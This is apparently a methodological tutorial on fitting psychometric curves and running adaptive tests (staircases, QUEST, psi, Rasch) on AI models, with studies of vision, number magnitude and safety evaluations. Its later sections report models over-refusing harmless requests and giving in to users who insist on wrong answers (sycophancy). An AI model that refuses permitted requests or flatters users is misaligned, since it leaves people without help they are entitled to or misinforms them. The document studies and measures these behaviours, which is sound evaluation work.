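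Estimating λ doesn't always remove the bias. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, could not reproduce Wichmann and Hill's nearly unbiased results and found significant bias in both thresholds and slopes even when λ was free to vary. The estimate of λ depends on trials near the top of the curve, and many designs have few of them, so an experimenter can add some very strong stimuli to locate the plateau. Prins also suggests fitting several conditions together with one shared lapse rate, which is reasonable if the same model and grader are used throughout.

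### When the curve never reaches the target

A fitting program will usually return a threshold even when the data don't contain one. Suppose the counts at levels 1 to 5 are 2, 6, 12, 16 and 16 out of 40, so the response rate levels off at 40%. A logistic curve with λ fixed at zero must keep rising towards 100%, and it crosses 50% at level 5.2. The response rate didn't rise between levels 4 and 5, so the data don't support a threshold at 5.2, even though it is only slightly beyond the tested range.

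If a model's response rate stays below 50% at every tested level, the experimenter should report this and give the highest observed rate. Choosing a lower target after seeing the data would make the threshold incomparable with other models' 50% thresholds. If the rate is above 50% at every level, the experimenter should report that the threshold, if there is one, lies below the tested range.

These cases are common enough to affect comparisons between models. In FlipAct, for example, nine models never reached 50%. Dropping such models from a ranking would also be misleading, because they are often the ones that respond least.

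### Intervals that resample items

A threshold estimate needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many simulated data sets. In *The psychometric function II*, Wichmann and Hill recommend the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new responses from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them, and records the new threshold. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form the interval. For the worked example, the interval is roughly 2.75 to 3.25.

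The parametric bootstrap assumes that all 200 responses are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 40 items, each presented once at every level, and that each item produces a response only from its own switching point upwards. Two items switch at level 1, four at level 2, fourteen at level 3, fourteen at level 4 and four at level 5, while two never switch. The counts are still 2, 6, 20, 34 and 38, but the threshold now depends on which 40 items the experimenter happened to write.

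To allow for this, the bootstrap should resample items:

1. Draw 40 items at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keep each item's responses at all five levels together.
2. Fit the curve to the new set and record its threshold, or record that the curve did not reach the target.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

The interval widens to about 2.64 to 3.36. If each item had several samples per level, they would all stay with the item too.

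Wichmann and Hill object to bootstraps that resample the data because they think two observers with identical fits in identical experiments should get identical intervals. Their objection makes sense when each response is an independent draw from the curve. Here, two data sets with identical counts should get different intervals because their responses depend on the items in different ways.

Schütt and colleagues offer another remedy for overdispersion, where data vary more than independent trials would. Their model lets the response probability fluctuate around the curve and widens the intervals to match. But this only accounts for variation that appears as scatter around the curve. The example has almost no such scatter because the same 40 items appear at every level. The experimenter therefore needs to know which response came from which item.

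Another option is to fit a separate curve to each item. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) did this for people's judgments of changes in the brightness of objects in photographs. They estimated a 75% threshold for each person and image, then averaged each image's thresholds over the people who had seen it. This shows differences between images but takes many more trials per item.

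### Checking the fit

A common measure of how far the data lie from the curve is the deviance:

D = 2 Σ [k ln(k / k̂) + (n − k) ln((n − k) / (n − k̂))]

where k̂ is the number of responses on the fitted curve. A perfect fit has a deviance of zero. The worked example has a deviance of 0.4. The seven-level example has a deviance of 11.4 when λ is fixed at zero and less than 0.2 when the fit estimates it, so the deviance would have exposed the ignored lapses.

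To judge whether a deviance is too large, Wichmann and Hill simulate 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve and count how often they get a deviance at least that large by chance. The textbook shortcut is to compare the deviance with a chi-squared distribution, but this can fail badly when there are few trials per level. In one simulation with 60 levels and two trials at each, the chi-squared test wrongly rejected 31% of the data sets.

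A fitted curve can have a good overall deviance and still be systematically wrong. Wichmann and Hill describe a visual experiment with 50 trials at each of ten levels, in which the deviance was unremarkable but the observed rates tended to lie above the curve where the curve was low and below it where the curve was high. This pattern was strong enough to reject the Weibull function. Plotting the observed rates against the curve is therefore worthwhile whatever the deviance is.

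### Early experiments on neural networks

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, applied the method of constant stimuli to five image-classification networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16. All five were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. For each type of object, they chose the image that the network classified most confidently, so that performance started at its best. They then distorted the image in 200 steps, for example by blurring it or changing its contrast. They ran similar tests on computer-generated objects, which they could also rotate and shrink.

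One task was a two-alternative forced choice. The network received a distorted image and two candidate matches, and its choice was the candidate that produced internal activations more similar to those for the distorted image. In the other task, the network had to pick the right label from 1,000.

RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed the accuracy over 15 neighbouring levels and summarised each curve by the area under it, rather than fitting a psychometric function. This avoids assuming a particular shape for the curve, but the area depends on the range of distortions tested, so two studies that stop at different amounts of blur will get different areas from the same network.

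Shrinking an object to a fifth of its size lowered accuracy on the matching task to around 60% or less (guessing would give 50%), even though the object's structure was still clearly visible. The five networks had similar curves, which the researchers took as a sign that training data mattered more than architecture. All five had the same training data, so the experiment could not test that explanation directly.

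People and networks showed some consistency in only two of eleven experiments. The human data were limited to five trials at a single distortion setting in each experiment. People also chose among three labels while the networks chose among 1,000, so chance performance was 33% for people and 0.1% for networks. The networks failed on some images people could recognise, but these data are not enough to determine how far apart the full curves were.

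*Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (Nicholson, 2020) later applied the approach to a more specialised task, recognising the same pedestrian in different images. It found that most models performed poorly on distorted images despite scoring well on standard tests.

*Psychlab* (2018) came closer to a human experiment. Leibo and colleagues placed a simulated computer monitor inside a 3D game. The game-playing agent UNREAL learned each task through rewards and answered by turning its gaze towards a target. One of the researchers did the same tasks with a mouse. The difficulty adapted to performance, so the design was not purely constant-stimuli, but it still produced a curve of accuracy against stimulus level.

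UNREAL needed a larger letter C than the person did to find the gap in it, even when both saw the same 84 × 84 pixels. Its contrast curve also had a different shape from the person's, with UNREAL doing worse at moderate contrasts and better at the lowest ones.

The two matched closely on Glass patterns, which are fields of dot pairs aligned to suggest circles. The observer had to tell a Glass pattern from random dots as the researchers added increasing noise. Both reached 75% correct when about half the pattern was intact. Neither could reliably detect patterns in which each pair had one black dot and one white dot, a failure already known in people.

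After finding that UNREAL had poor acuity, Leibo and colleagues showed that it also learned faster about large objects than small ones. They therefore gave it a simple version of the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, by sampling the centre of the image more densely than the edges. This improved UNREAL's performance on all eight of the laser-tag games they tried.

### Contrast sensitivity measured from answers

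Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so an experimenter can ask them about an image directly. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed models patches of visual noise that varied in contrast and spatial frequency (how fine or coarse the texture is), and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?"

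The study used 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8, with ten images for each combination of contrast, frequency and prompt. It fitted a Weibull function for each frequency and prompt and took the 50% point as the threshold. Ten answers give a very rough response rate at any one contrast level, but each curve is fitted to about 1,600 answers. In this literature, sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, which is a different quantity from d'. A threshold of 0.02, for example, gives a sensitivity of 50.

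Plotting this sensitivity against frequency gives a contrast sensitivity function. People see medium-sized textures best, so their curve peaks in the middle. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared eight open models with a standard human curve and found that none matched both its shape and its level. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but tied for the largest error in absolute sensitivity. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest absolute error but a correlation of only 0.54.

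Results varied considerably across the 25 prompt wordings, most of all for the InternVL2.5 models. Some of this variation is expected because the prompts ask different questions. A patch of visual noise is clearly "a noise" but only debatably "a motif". Averaging over such prompts mixes a model's ability to see the texture with its understanding of the noun. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered more consistently, but that could reflect a tendency to say "yes" to everything.

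The fitted function omits γ and λ, so it assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image. If a model does so 30% of the time, its curve reaches 50% when F is only 0.29, and a lax criterion is mistaken for extra sensitivity. The design includes images with zero contrast, which provide the data needed to estimate γ.

Even so, some evidence suggests that the curves reflect how the models process images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B on ordinary photographs, removing or disturbing one band of frequencies at a time. Classification accuracy fell most at the frequencies where each model's measured sensitivity was highest. A tendency to answer "yes" would not produce this pattern. The test covers only these two models, which belong to the same family and were chosen because their curves had a clear peak.

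### Contrast sensitivity measured from representations

An experimenter can also compare a model's internal responses instead of its answers. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics...*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the image encoders of 45 models, which turn an image into a long list of numbers. The researchers gave each encoder a plain grey image and one with a faint pattern, then measured the angle between the two lists. An angle of zero means the encoder treats the images as equivalent.

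This measure does not give a threshold for the encoder, because the encoder has no criterion for how large an angle counts as "seeing" the pattern. Cai and colleagues instead started from human thresholds. In the detection and masking tests, they varied the contrast from half to twice the human threshold and checked whether the angle grew in step with it across different frequencies, brightnesses or sizes. A model with human-like vision should produce about the same angle at the human threshold in every condition.

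None of the models that Cai and colleagues examined in detail followed the human curve for detecting faint patterns. The match was better for contrast masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP matched human masking data at least as well as a program designed to imitate human vision did. The researchers suggest this is because training photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds.

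Some choices in the method made it more likely to find that the models resemble people. The researchers tried several measures of internal difference and kept the angle because it agreed best with the human data. They also found that the models, like people, lost sensitivity in dark images. They acknowledge that the standard image format may explain this, since it compresses brightness in a way that partly imitates human vision.

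The two studies measure different stages of processing. An encoder may represent a faint pattern that never affects the language model's answer, and a "yes" from the language model may depend more on the prompt than on the image. Measuring the encoder's representations directly removes the effects of prompt wording and response criterion, but the experimenter must then choose a measure of difference that the model may not use.

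### Weber's law in language models

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models follow Weber's law when they compare quantities, measuring both the models' representations and their answers. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and Qwen-2.5-7B was added later. All three models were instruction-tuned.

Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in short sentences and recorded the models' internal activations. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The distances between activations fitted this scale better than a linear one in every layer in the main analysis. Durations and lengths gave the same result.

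Small numbers are much more common than large ones in the web text that Cacioli analysed, and a logarithmic code represents quantities with that distribution efficiently. This may explain the pattern, but Cacioli did not vary the training data to test this.

The behavioural test was a forced choice between quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli summarised each model's performance as a Weber fraction, the relative difference between quantities at which the model reaches the threshold. Human Weber fractions for numbers are typically 0.10 to 0.25.

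| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not stated |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

Llama and Qwen have estimates in the human range, but their intervals extend well beyond it, partly because of the range of stimuli. Llama already answered 75.2% of the questions correctly when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by only 5%, so the experiment barely sampled the lower half of its curve. Smaller differences would have located the threshold more precisely. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio, contrary to Weber's law, even though its representations were also logarithmic.

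The gap between representation and behaviour was wider for durations and lengths. Llama and Mistral represented both logarithmically, but their answers were no better than chance, so Cacioli did not estimate Weber fractions. However, the questions mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently, so they may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the amounts. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this case but did not run it.

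Mistral also scored 50% when comparing ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83, because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. But it did much better when the quantities were written in words or included in a short story. Failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

Cacioli then tested whether the models use these representations by pushing their activations in the direction that corresponds to larger numbers. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer about four times as much as a push in a random direction did. In a later layer, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one, although the logarithmic pattern was strongest there. The later layer may still use the information in a way that a push in a single direction cannot reveal.

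A difference between two internal representations shows that information about the stimulus is present at that point in the model, but not that it affects the answer. Inferring from a lack of difference is safer, because if two prompts produced identical activations everywhere that later processing could draw on, the model could respond to them differently only by chance.

### Human-like curves and human-like mechanisms

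A human-like S-shaped curve is by itself very weak evidence that a model works as people do, because many processes produce that shape, including a mixture of items that each switch abruptly.

A matching threshold is somewhat better evidence, but different processes can produce the same threshold. Qwen's Weber fraction is close to typical human values, which psychologists usually attribute to an approximate sense of number. Yet Qwen answered with very high confidence, and Cacioli describes its processing as "near-exact". UNREAL matched a person's threshold for Glass patterns even though its acuity for small letters was poorer, so the match did not extend to vision in general.

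Failures that a system shares with people are more persuasive, especially when nobody designed the system to have them. The best example here is UNREAL's trouble with black-and-white dot pairs, which suggests that UNREAL and people share some step, perhaps an early one that links dots of the same brightness. Many systems without that step would also produce an S-shaped curve for ordinary Glass patterns, but there would be no particular reason to expect them to fail on patterns made of black-and-white pairs.

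Testing a proposed mechanism requires a case where it and the alternatives predict different results. If a model compares numbers by their ratio, changing the units should not affect its answer once it has converted them. If a layer carries the quantity that the model compares, altering that quantity in that layer should change the answer by a predictable amount. Such experiments can distinguish two mechanisms even when their psychometric functions are identical.

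## Finding a threshold with fewer trials: staircases and Bayesian methods

In the worked fit, 80 of the 200 trials were at levels 1 and 5, where the model's response was almost certain in advance. An adaptive method avoids such trials by using the responses so far to choose the next stimulus level.

### Why trials near the threshold count most

A response with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. It may seem odd that the noisiest trials are the most useful, but they also fall where the curve is steepest, so a small shift in the threshold changes p the most there. For a logistic curve, p changes by βp(1 − p) per unit of shift. The information that one trial gives about the threshold is the square of this rate divided by the variance:

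information = [βp(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = β²p(1 − p)

The standard error of the threshold is one divided by the square root of the total information. These are the values for the worked fit, which had a slope of 1.59 and a threshold of 3:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | 4% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| Information per trial | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

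One trial at level 3 gives more information about the threshold than six trials at level 1. If the experimenter already knew the slope, about 97 trials at level 3 would locate the threshold as precisely as the original 200 did.

Trials at the threshold give no information about the slope, which is easiest to estimate from levels where p is about 8% or 92%. An experimenter who also wants to estimate the slope, guess rate or lapse rate must add some catch trials and some very strong stimuli.

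In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the 50% guess rate raises the most informative stimulus level to the one where about 81% of responses are correct. Even at that level, a trial gives only about 36% as much information as the best yes/no trial on the same underlying curve.

### The up-down staircase

The simplest adaptive method needs no curve at all:

1. Start at a level that should clearly produce a response.
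2. Present one trial. Lower the level by one step after a response, and raise it by one step after a non-response.
3. Note each reversal, which is a trial that changes the direction of travel.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals, such as six or eight.
5. Average the levels at the reversals, leaving out the first one or two because they depend on the starting level.

Here is an invented run on the model from the worked fit, starting at level 5 with a step of 1:

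| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Response | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reversal | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |

Without the first two reversals, the estimate is (2 + 3 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 2.75, which is close to 3. But twelve trials can't give much precision. Even if all 12 had been at level 3, the standard error would be 0.36.

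A staircase with large steps reaches the threshold quickly but then jumps back and forth across it, so experimenters often begin with large steps and shorten them after the first few reversals.

The staircase settles at the level where a step down is as likely as a step up. In the run above, if p is the probability of a response, a step down has probability p and a step up has probability 1 − p, so it settles where p = 0.5. A two-down one-up staircase lowers the level only after two responses in a row, which happens with probability p², and raises it after any non-response. It settles where p² = 0.5, or p ≈ 0.707. A three-down one-up staircase settles where p³ = 0.5, or p ≈ 0.794. For the model in the worked fit, the 70.7% point is at level 3.55 and the 79.4% point is at level 3.85.

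The target matters most in forced-choice tasks. A one-down one-up staircase aims for 50% correct, which an observer can achieve by guessing between two options. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier study of car acceleration used this rule, so its thresholds may not mark differences that drivers can reliably feel.

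Another way to move the target is to make the steps up and down different lengths. The level stops drifting when the average step is zero:

step up × (1 − p) = step down × p, so step up / step down = p / (1 − p)

A staircase that targets 75% correct needs upward steps three times as long as its downward steps. Lilljebjörn and colleagues targeted two-thirds, so they made the upward steps twice as long. In their study, professional test drivers compared pairs of launches in a simulated truck that differed in acceleration by 4% to 12%, with 20 trials for each simulator setting. The researchers used the staircase only to choose the difference for each trial, then fitted a psychometric function to the responses. This combination suits language models too, because the fit uses every response and can show whether a rising curve describes the data.

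### QUEST, psi and QUEST+

A staircase chooses the next level from only the last few responses, while a Bayesian method uses all of them. The Bayesian method starts with a probability for each candidate threshold. After every trial, it multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed response if that candidate were the true threshold.

Suppose the candidates are 2, 3 and 4, all equally probable, the slope is 1.59, and the model responds at level 3:

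| Candidate threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the trial | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a response at level 3 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Probability after the trial | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last row is each product divided by the sum of all the products, 0.5. If the model then fails to respond on a second trial at level 3, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26.

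The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next level, as Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024) recount in *NEST*. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, tests the most probable threshold. After the first response in the example, that is level 2. The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, chooses the level that should reduce the uncertainty most. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, give the general formula for this expected information gain:

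gain(x) = H(now) − average H(after a trial at x)

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The average weights each possible response by its probability. After the first response, the expected gain is 0.12 bits at level 2, 0.17 at level 3 and 0.11 at level 4, so Psi would test level 3 again, even though 2 is now the most probable threshold.

Psi can estimate the slope along with the threshold by assigning a probability to every combination of the two. Watson's QUEST+ (2017) extends the approach to experiments with more than two possible responses. An experimenter could use it when a grader sorts answers into compliance, partial compliance and refusal.

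A variant called psi-marginal counts only information about the parameters the experimenter wants to estimate. For example, *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) uses QUEST+ to gain information about all four parameters of the curve, and psi-marginal to gain information about only the threshold and slope. Psi-marginal is the better choice unless the lapse rate is itself of interest, for instance because the lapses are refusals, in which case QUEST+ is better.

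*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) simulated tests of depth perception with 60 to 120 trials. When performance rose steadily with the stimulus, the Bayesian methods had median biases below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for fixed levels. With 120 trials, psi-marginal's estimates were 3.6 times less spread out than those from fixed levels. Part of the difference in bias came from fixing the lapse rate in the fits. Fixed levels do worst when the range of possible thresholds is wide, so an experimenter who already knows roughly where the threshold lies can expect to save fewer trials with a Bayesian method.

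All these methods depend on their starting assumptions. If the true threshold lies outside the list of candidates, the probability concentrates on the nearest candidate, and more trials only make that wrong estimate look more certain.

### When to adapt with an AI model

Adaptive methods save trials but take longer, because each trial must wait for the one before it. Suppose one run of an AI agent takes two hours and costs $10. Two hundred runs at fixed levels cost $2,000 but can finish in two hours in parallel. A 60-trial staircase costs $600 and takes five days. A good compromise is to run several staircases in parallel, each on a different task. Ten staircases of 12 trials each would cost $1,200 and finish in a day.

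With short prompts, fixed stimulus levels are usually better than adaptive ones. Hundreds of one-word answers cost little, can be collected in parallel, and show the whole psychometric curve. There is even less reason to use an adaptive method if the model's token probabilities are available.

A deterministic response allows a still faster search. If the model decodes greedily and its answer switches only once as the level rises, the experimenter can find the switch by bisection, which means testing the middle level, discarding the half that cannot contain the switch, and repeating. With the 160 contrast levels that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used, bisection could locate the switch for a single image in eight answers.

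The condition that the model switches only once is easy to violate. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a sequence contained, testing every length once in ascending order. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gave the exact count. Near that limit, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths that was typically a tenth of the capacity.

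Bisection can miss the real limit here, because in 284 of 296 measurements the first wrong answer was an isolated slip at a length well below it. A bisection that tests such a length discards every longer one and never returns to them. If a model slips on 2% of the lengths below its limit, and the search tests five of them, the chance of hitting at least one slip is about 10%. Repeating the same prompt may repeat the slip, so testing a neighbouring length is a better check. Dai and Fan avoided the problem by fitting a step to the full record of right and wrong answers.

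Researchers have very rarely applied these methods directly to language models. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that ran an up-down staircase, QUEST or psi on a language model, and one that used a closely related method. The searches may have missed some papers.

The one example is *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026). They steered models towards irrelevant topics and studied whether the models corrected themselves partway through an answer. Weak steering had no effect, strong steering produced nonsense, and the useful strength varied between steering directions. For each direction, they therefore searched for the strength at which a model judge gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100.

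McKenzie and colleagues used probabilistic bisection, which keeps a probability for every possible location of the crossing, tests the median, and shifts probability towards the side indicated by each noisy result. This is essentially a Bayesian staircase that assumes a step instead of an S-shaped curve. They caution that exact calibration was difficult because most answers were either on topic or completely derailed. In the main experiment, Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts averaged 26.3 points, fairly near the target. The model restarted its answer in 7.4% of trials, compared with a peak of 2.7% in a separate test that applied the same strength to every direction.

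### How adaptive methods go wrong

McKenzie and colleagues based their search on the judge's score, which is suitable because it falls as steering gets stronger. Self-correction is most frequent at intermediate strengths, so a staircase that tracked it could have settled on either side of the peak or reached the end of the scale without settling.

Chopin and colleagues explain that if the response rate rises and then falls, a staircase aimed at 75% may have two places to settle. On the falling side, each failure raises the level, which makes the next failure more likely. In their simulations, Bayesian methods that assumed a steadily rising curve did no better, with median biases above 4,000%. Using a curve that could fall again brought the bias below 5%. Language models can produce such reversals too, as when Command R+ avoided strong pain but accepted "excruciating" pain. A few trials across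 the whole range before the adaptive run would reveal the larger reversals.

Flat curves are harder to notice, because a staircase always returns a number. In FlipAct, for example, the rate of Yes answers stayed near 50% at every positive score. A one-down one-up staircase on this plateau would be close to a random walk, and its average would depend mostly on the starting level and the ends of the scale. Running one staircase from the top of the scale and another from the bottom is an easy check, since the two should converge if there is a threshold.

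Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers who answered at random. With the more flexible curve, the fixed-level method gave a measurable threshold for more than half of them, and psi did so for more than a fifth. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120.

A Bayesian method also gives overconfident estimates if the experimenter treats repeated samples of one prompt as independent trials. Suppose a model always responds to a particular prompt at level 3. After ten samples of that prompt, the update from the earlier example assigns a 99% probability to a threshold of 2, although a single answer justified only 55%. An experimenter can draw a new item for every trial, which gives a threshold for the pool of items, or run a separate staircase for each item and compare the results.

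Each trial should also start in a fresh conversation, because leftover context can affect the response and therefore the choice of the next level. A criterion that shifts during the run would move the staircase in the same way as a change in sensitivity.

Finally, the levels may be in the wrong order for the model under test. If level 3 is easier for the model than level 4, lowering the level after a success can make the task easier instead of harder. This risk is greatest when the order comes from other observers, as it does in adaptive tests.

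### Adaptive tests and the Rasch model

An adaptive test chooses items by their difficulty instead of changing one property of a stimulus. The simplest statistical basis is the Rasch model, a form of item response theory:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in units called logits. A model passes an item half the time when θ = b, 73% of the time when θ is one logit above b, and 88% when it is two logits above. Ability is therefore a 50% threshold on a scale of item difficulty. The information from one trial is again p(1 − p), so the most informative item is one the model is expected to pass about half the time.

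*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the usual adaptive testing procedure to medical questions. The test starts with a random item, updates the ability estimate after each answer, and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. It can stop when the standard error falls below a chosen value. *JudgeAgent* (2025) uses a simpler rule, moving between easy, medium and hard questions according to the model's average score. The average changes more slowly as answers accumulate, so a model that starts badly needs a longer and longer run of correct answers to move up.

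Adaptive testing requires items of known difficulty. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS, both from 2025, start from existing pools of items and select the most informative ones for each model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Fluid Benchmarking used the responses of 102 models to calibrate its items and needed only a fiftieth of the questions on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Fluid Benchmarking also lets each item have its own slope. ATLAS first removes questions that nearly every model answers correctly and those whose results agree poorly with overall scores. Neither method can help if the pool contains no items with difficulty near the new model's ability, or if nobody has built a calibrated pool for the behaviour in question.

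### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues designed Dynamic Boundary Evaluation to fill these gaps. It is the closest thing to a large adaptive threshold measurement of safety behaviour. It covers four categories: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless requests that look harmful (over-refusal), following instructions with several constraints, and resisting sycophancy (giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer).

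Each item combines a basic request with up to three modifiers that make it harder to handle correctly, such as a change of framing, an extra constraint or a persuasive objection. The researchers generated 500 random items per category and tested them on nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

The design allows 40 trials for each pair of model and item, or 180,000 responses per category. To reduce this number, the researchers ran 14 trials first and dropped an item if every model passed all 14 or failed all 14. A model with a true pass rate of 20% has a 4.4% chance of failing 14 times in a row. This saved 15% of the trials on average.

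The repeats also let researchers check the Rasch model. If it predicts a 50% pass rate and the true rate is 80%, a single trial can't reveal the error, but 40 trials usually will. The researchers kept the items that at least one AI model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, then estimated all the difficulties and abilities together.

A new model first takes an adaptive test on these items. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search generates new items that it passes about half the time. The search rewards each candidate item according to its observed pass rate:

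reward = 1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|

The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 at a pass rate of 0% or 100%. The search tends to add modifiers when items are too easy and use fewer when they are too hard. This resembles a staircase in the number of modifiers, except that the search also learns which requests and modifiers work well. The reference models then answer the new items, which places those items on the existing scale.

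To test the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each reference model in each category and compared the items it found with the Rasch predictions. The average predicted pass rate was between 35% and 71% in 35 of the 36 cases. More able models received harder items, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.97.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on harmful requests. The search was meant to find items that the DeepSeek model would pass about half the time, but the Rasch model predicted an average pass rate of 83% on the selected items. The shared order of difficulty does not describe the DeepSeek model well, so a staircase that follows that order could give a misleading threshold.

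The researchers then tested five new models from families outside the reference group. This table compares the adaptive estimate with the estimate from all the original items:

| Category | Items kept | Range of reference models (logits) | New models outside the range | Average gap, inside the range | Average gap, outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | −0.76 to +1.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
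| Avoiding over-refusal | 299 | −1.27 to +0.81 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Following instructions | 183 | −1.25 to +0.96 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 416 | −2.44 to +2.18 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

The adaptive test is fairly accurate inside the range and often poor outside it, where few items are near the model's ability. Adding about 50 new items to each set helped in some cases. For Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests, the adaptive and full estimates were 4.91 and 3.60 before the addition and 3.12 and 3.28 after it. For phi-4, however, the two estimates still differed by 0.54 logits, although their standard errors were below 0.05. Those standard errors assume that the Rasch model and the item difficulties are correct.

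Wang and colleagues tested part of that assumption by removing one reference model at a time. The order of the items hardly changed, and no removed model's estimated ability moved by more than 0.082 logits. But the typical shift in an item's difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce under the Rasch model, and in every category at least one item moved by more than 10 logits. The scale is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how a particular model will respond to a particular item. Three of the four categories also use a model as judge, and running 40 trials per item does not remove the judge's systematic errors.

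"Ability" is a misleading name for a position on the refusal scale. Falcon-H1R-7B refused harmful requests more reliably than any of the reference models, but it also refused harmless requests more often than any of them. A general readiness to refuse would produce both results, even if the model were no better than the others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

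## Separating sensitivity from willingness to respond

Suppose two models receive the same harmful and harmless requests. Model P refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, while Model Q refuses 70% and 10%. Model P, like Falcon-H1R-7B in Wang and colleagues' tests, does better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Researchers can use signal detection theory to determine whether the two models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or only in how readily they refuse.

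### Two distributions and a cut-off

In this example, the amount of evidence of harm varies among harmless requests and among harmful ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the two distributions are normal (bell-shaped), overlap and have the same standard deviation. If we measure evidence in units of that standard deviation and place the average harmless request at 0, the average harmful request is at d', the sensitivity. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, k.

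The hit rate H is the share of the harmful distribution above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the harmless distribution above it:

H = Φ(d' − k)

F = Φ(−k)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The function z reverses this, so z(84%) is 1. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d' − k and z(F) = −k, and subtracting the second from the first removes the cut-off:

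d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two averages, d'/2, where neither answer is favoured:

c = k − d'/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the model responds readily, and a positive c means that it requires more evidence before responding. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the average signal is at 2 and the cut-off is at 0.5. The hit rate is then 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. The formulas recover d' = 2 and c = −0.5 from these rates.

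These are the results for Models P and Q:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 30% | 1.28 | −0.52 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% |
| Model Q | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | +0.38 | 80% |

The models are equally sensitive and have opposite biases. Making Model P less ready to refuse could give it Model Q's refusal rates. But refusing 90% of harmful requests and only 10% of harmless ones requires a d' of 2.56, and changing the criterion cannot raise d' to that level.

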